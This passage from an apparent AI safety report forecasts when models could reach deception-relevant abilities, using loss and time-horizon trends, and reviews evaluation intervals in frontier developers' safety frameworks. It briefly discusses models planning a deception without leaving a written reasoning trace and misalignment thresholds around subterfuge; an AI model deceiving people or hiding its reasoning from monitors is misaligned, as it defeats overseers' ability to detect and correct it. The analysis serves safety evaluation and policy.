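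A forecast stated as a pretraining loss has to be converted into time differently, using the rate at which the loss is falling. OpenAI has published the losses of 13 of its base models on a fixed sample of its own code. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year since then. An ability that appears at a loss 0.05 below the current one would be 27 months away at the old rate but less than 4 months at the new one.

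*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist, released these figures and proposes loss as a metric that developers could share and use to inform safety standards. This would help forecasters because loss already reflects improvements in pretraining algorithms, which outsiders otherwise have to guess.

### The trend in time horizons

For abilities that involve many steps, forecasters can also use METR's time horizon, the length of task that an AI agent completes in half of its attempts, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months, or about 10-fold growth a year. The original METR study, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, found a doubling time of about seven months since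 2019, or 3.3-fold growth a year.

Suppose a certain deception would take a skilled person 100 hours. Public models now have time horizons of up to 27 hours, so they would need 1.9 more doublings to reach 100. That would take about 7 months at the new rate and 13 months at the old one.

This conversion assumes that skill at deception follows the trend for METR's tasks, which mostly involve software. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress sped up on three metrics concentrated in programming and mathematics, where computers can easily check answers. It cautions that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks without such checks. Long deceptive conversations are hard to check automatically, so the seven-month figure may be too short.

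Benchmarks can also overstate what models do in practice. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared extrapolated METR horizons with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. A forecaster should therefore specify whether they are predicting success on a prepared test or in a real organisation.

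Individual measurements of the horizon are uncertain too. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra forecast a horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 20th to 80th percentile range of 15 to 40 hours. Weeks later, METR measured about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, up from about 5 hours for its predecessor. Cotra then called her forecast much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). But METR's measurement had a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, because the test had few tasks long enough to challenge the model. The November figure of 27 hours, from newer and harder tasks, is close to Cotra's original estimate. One noisy result near the limit of a test is therefore a weak reason to revise a forecast.

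### Progress without more pretraining

Better algorithms can make an onset come sooner even if the developer doesn't use more compute than planned. Suppose the new model's training recipe needs only half as much compute to reach a given loss. The planned run of 5 times the current compute is then equivalent to 10 times, and the chance that the model passes the onset rises from 22% to about 63%. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a METR researcher as saying that gains in compute efficiency appear to be a very large part of the recent acceleration.

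Post-training and longer reasoning can have the same effect after pretraining has ended. In the example, the central forecast is that the log-odds of success rise by 3 with every tenfold increase in compute. If better post-training adds 1 to the log-odds, that is equivalent to a 2.15-fold increase in compute, and the onset moves from 8 times the current compute to 3.7 times. The finished model would pass 60% of attempts instead of 35%.

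*Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (Ward, Gould and Woodruff) found that the length of task models can complete without writing out their reasoning has doubled roughly every year, much more slowly than METR's standard time horizon. The two trends cover different tasks and periods, so the difference between them doesn't directly measure how much written reasoning adds. But it suggests that models may be able to plan a deception before they can do so without leaving a written trace.

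*METR time horizons*, a post on the forum LessWrong, predicted in early 2026 that progress would slow that year or the next, once reinforcement learning used a sizable share of compute. The 3.6-month doubling time in November shows no slowdown yet. Evaluators should therefore test again after each major round of post-training, and whenever a developer gives a model better tools or more time to reason, even if its pretraining hasn't changed.

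### Test intervals in company frameworks

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* covers the policies of 12 companies. Most of these companies define dangerous capability levels and compare them with evaluation results. The comparison can show whether a model has crossed a threshold, but a developer needs a forecast to know how soon the next model will.

Anthropic's policy once had a schedule similar to the one in the example. The October 2024 version required a comprehensive assessment after a 4-fold increase in effective compute or six months of accumulated post-training improvements. Anthropic had extended the time limit from three months because it found that the shorter limit led teams to favour frequent tests over thorough ones. It also dropped a requirement for a 6-fold buffer in that version, because it judged that the science of evaluations was not mature enough to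 predict how large the buffer should be.

The evidence on forecasting supports that judgement. The longest successful forecast of onset from fine-tuning extrapolated by a factor of 4.3, which covers the 4-fold interval but not the 6-fold buffer. Extrapolation with hints reached much further, but only in a backtest of one model's score.

Anthropic's current version, in force since July 2026, commits the company to publishing a Risk Report every three to six months and sets no interval based on compute. Anthropic also publishes a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model, or within 30 days of determining that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research. These are deadlines for publication, and Anthropic can test more often. The table shows how much effective compute would grow over each period.

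| Interval | At 9-fold annual growth | At 81-fold annual growth |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 1.2 times | 1.4 times |
| 3 months | 1.7 times | 3 times |
| 6 months | 3 times | 9 times |

At the slower rate, all three intervals are within the range of the fine-tuning forecasts. At the faster rate, the best forecast would cover only about four months. The 30-day limit is short enough, but the 30 days start only when Anthropic concludes that the risk has increased, which may be some time after the ability appears.

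The policy describes its misalignment threshold in words, including a "moderate capacity for autonomous, goal-directed operation and subterfuge", and gives no test score. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, but lists possible sudden changes with scale as a limitation of its analysis. The company also plans a policy on the pace of development, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026). If models grew more slowly, the same extrapolation factor would cover more calendar time.

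Google DeepMind's approach comes closer to forecasting. Version 2.0 of its framework called for "early warning evaluations" with an alert threshold to flag when a model may be nearing a critical capability level. The company also planned, where appropriate, to assess the likelihood of exceptional increases in capability before and during training. Google DeepMind (2025) describes early-warning evaluations as the core of its later risk assessment process, and the current version of the framework, 3.1, adds Tracked Capability Levels in certain domains. The commentary *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* welcomes the new levels but objects that the framework still relies on internal judgement with limited external accountability.

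An alert threshold has to allow for the progress a model could make before the next test. If the developer in the invented example tests every six months and compute grows 9-fold a year, compute triples between tests. A model that will reach a 50% pass rate by the next test then passes about 19% of attempts now. If progress doubles in speed, to 81-fold annual growth, such a model passes only about 5% now, so the developer has to lower the alert threshold from 19% to 5% or test every three months instead.

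OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires the company to sufficiently reduce the risks of a model that reaches the High capability threshold before deploying it. For a model that reaches the Critical threshold, the framework also requires safeguards during development. A developer can't reliably have those safeguards ready in time unless it predicts the ability before training ends.

OpenAI has given this kind of advance notice for cybersecurity. It first announced that its Astra model might reach the Critical threshold, and after more tests, *Path to Astra* confirmed that it had. The warning concerned a specific model and a skill that evaluators can test directly, so it is weak evidence of how early OpenAI could predict a deception-relevant ability.

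OpenAI is also adding checks at several stages of development. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, describes reviews before a model moves from research to staff use and then to release. These checks can catch abilities that post-training brings out, which a schedule based only on pretraining compute would miss. For deception, the developer would still have to decide beforehand which test score would stop the run.
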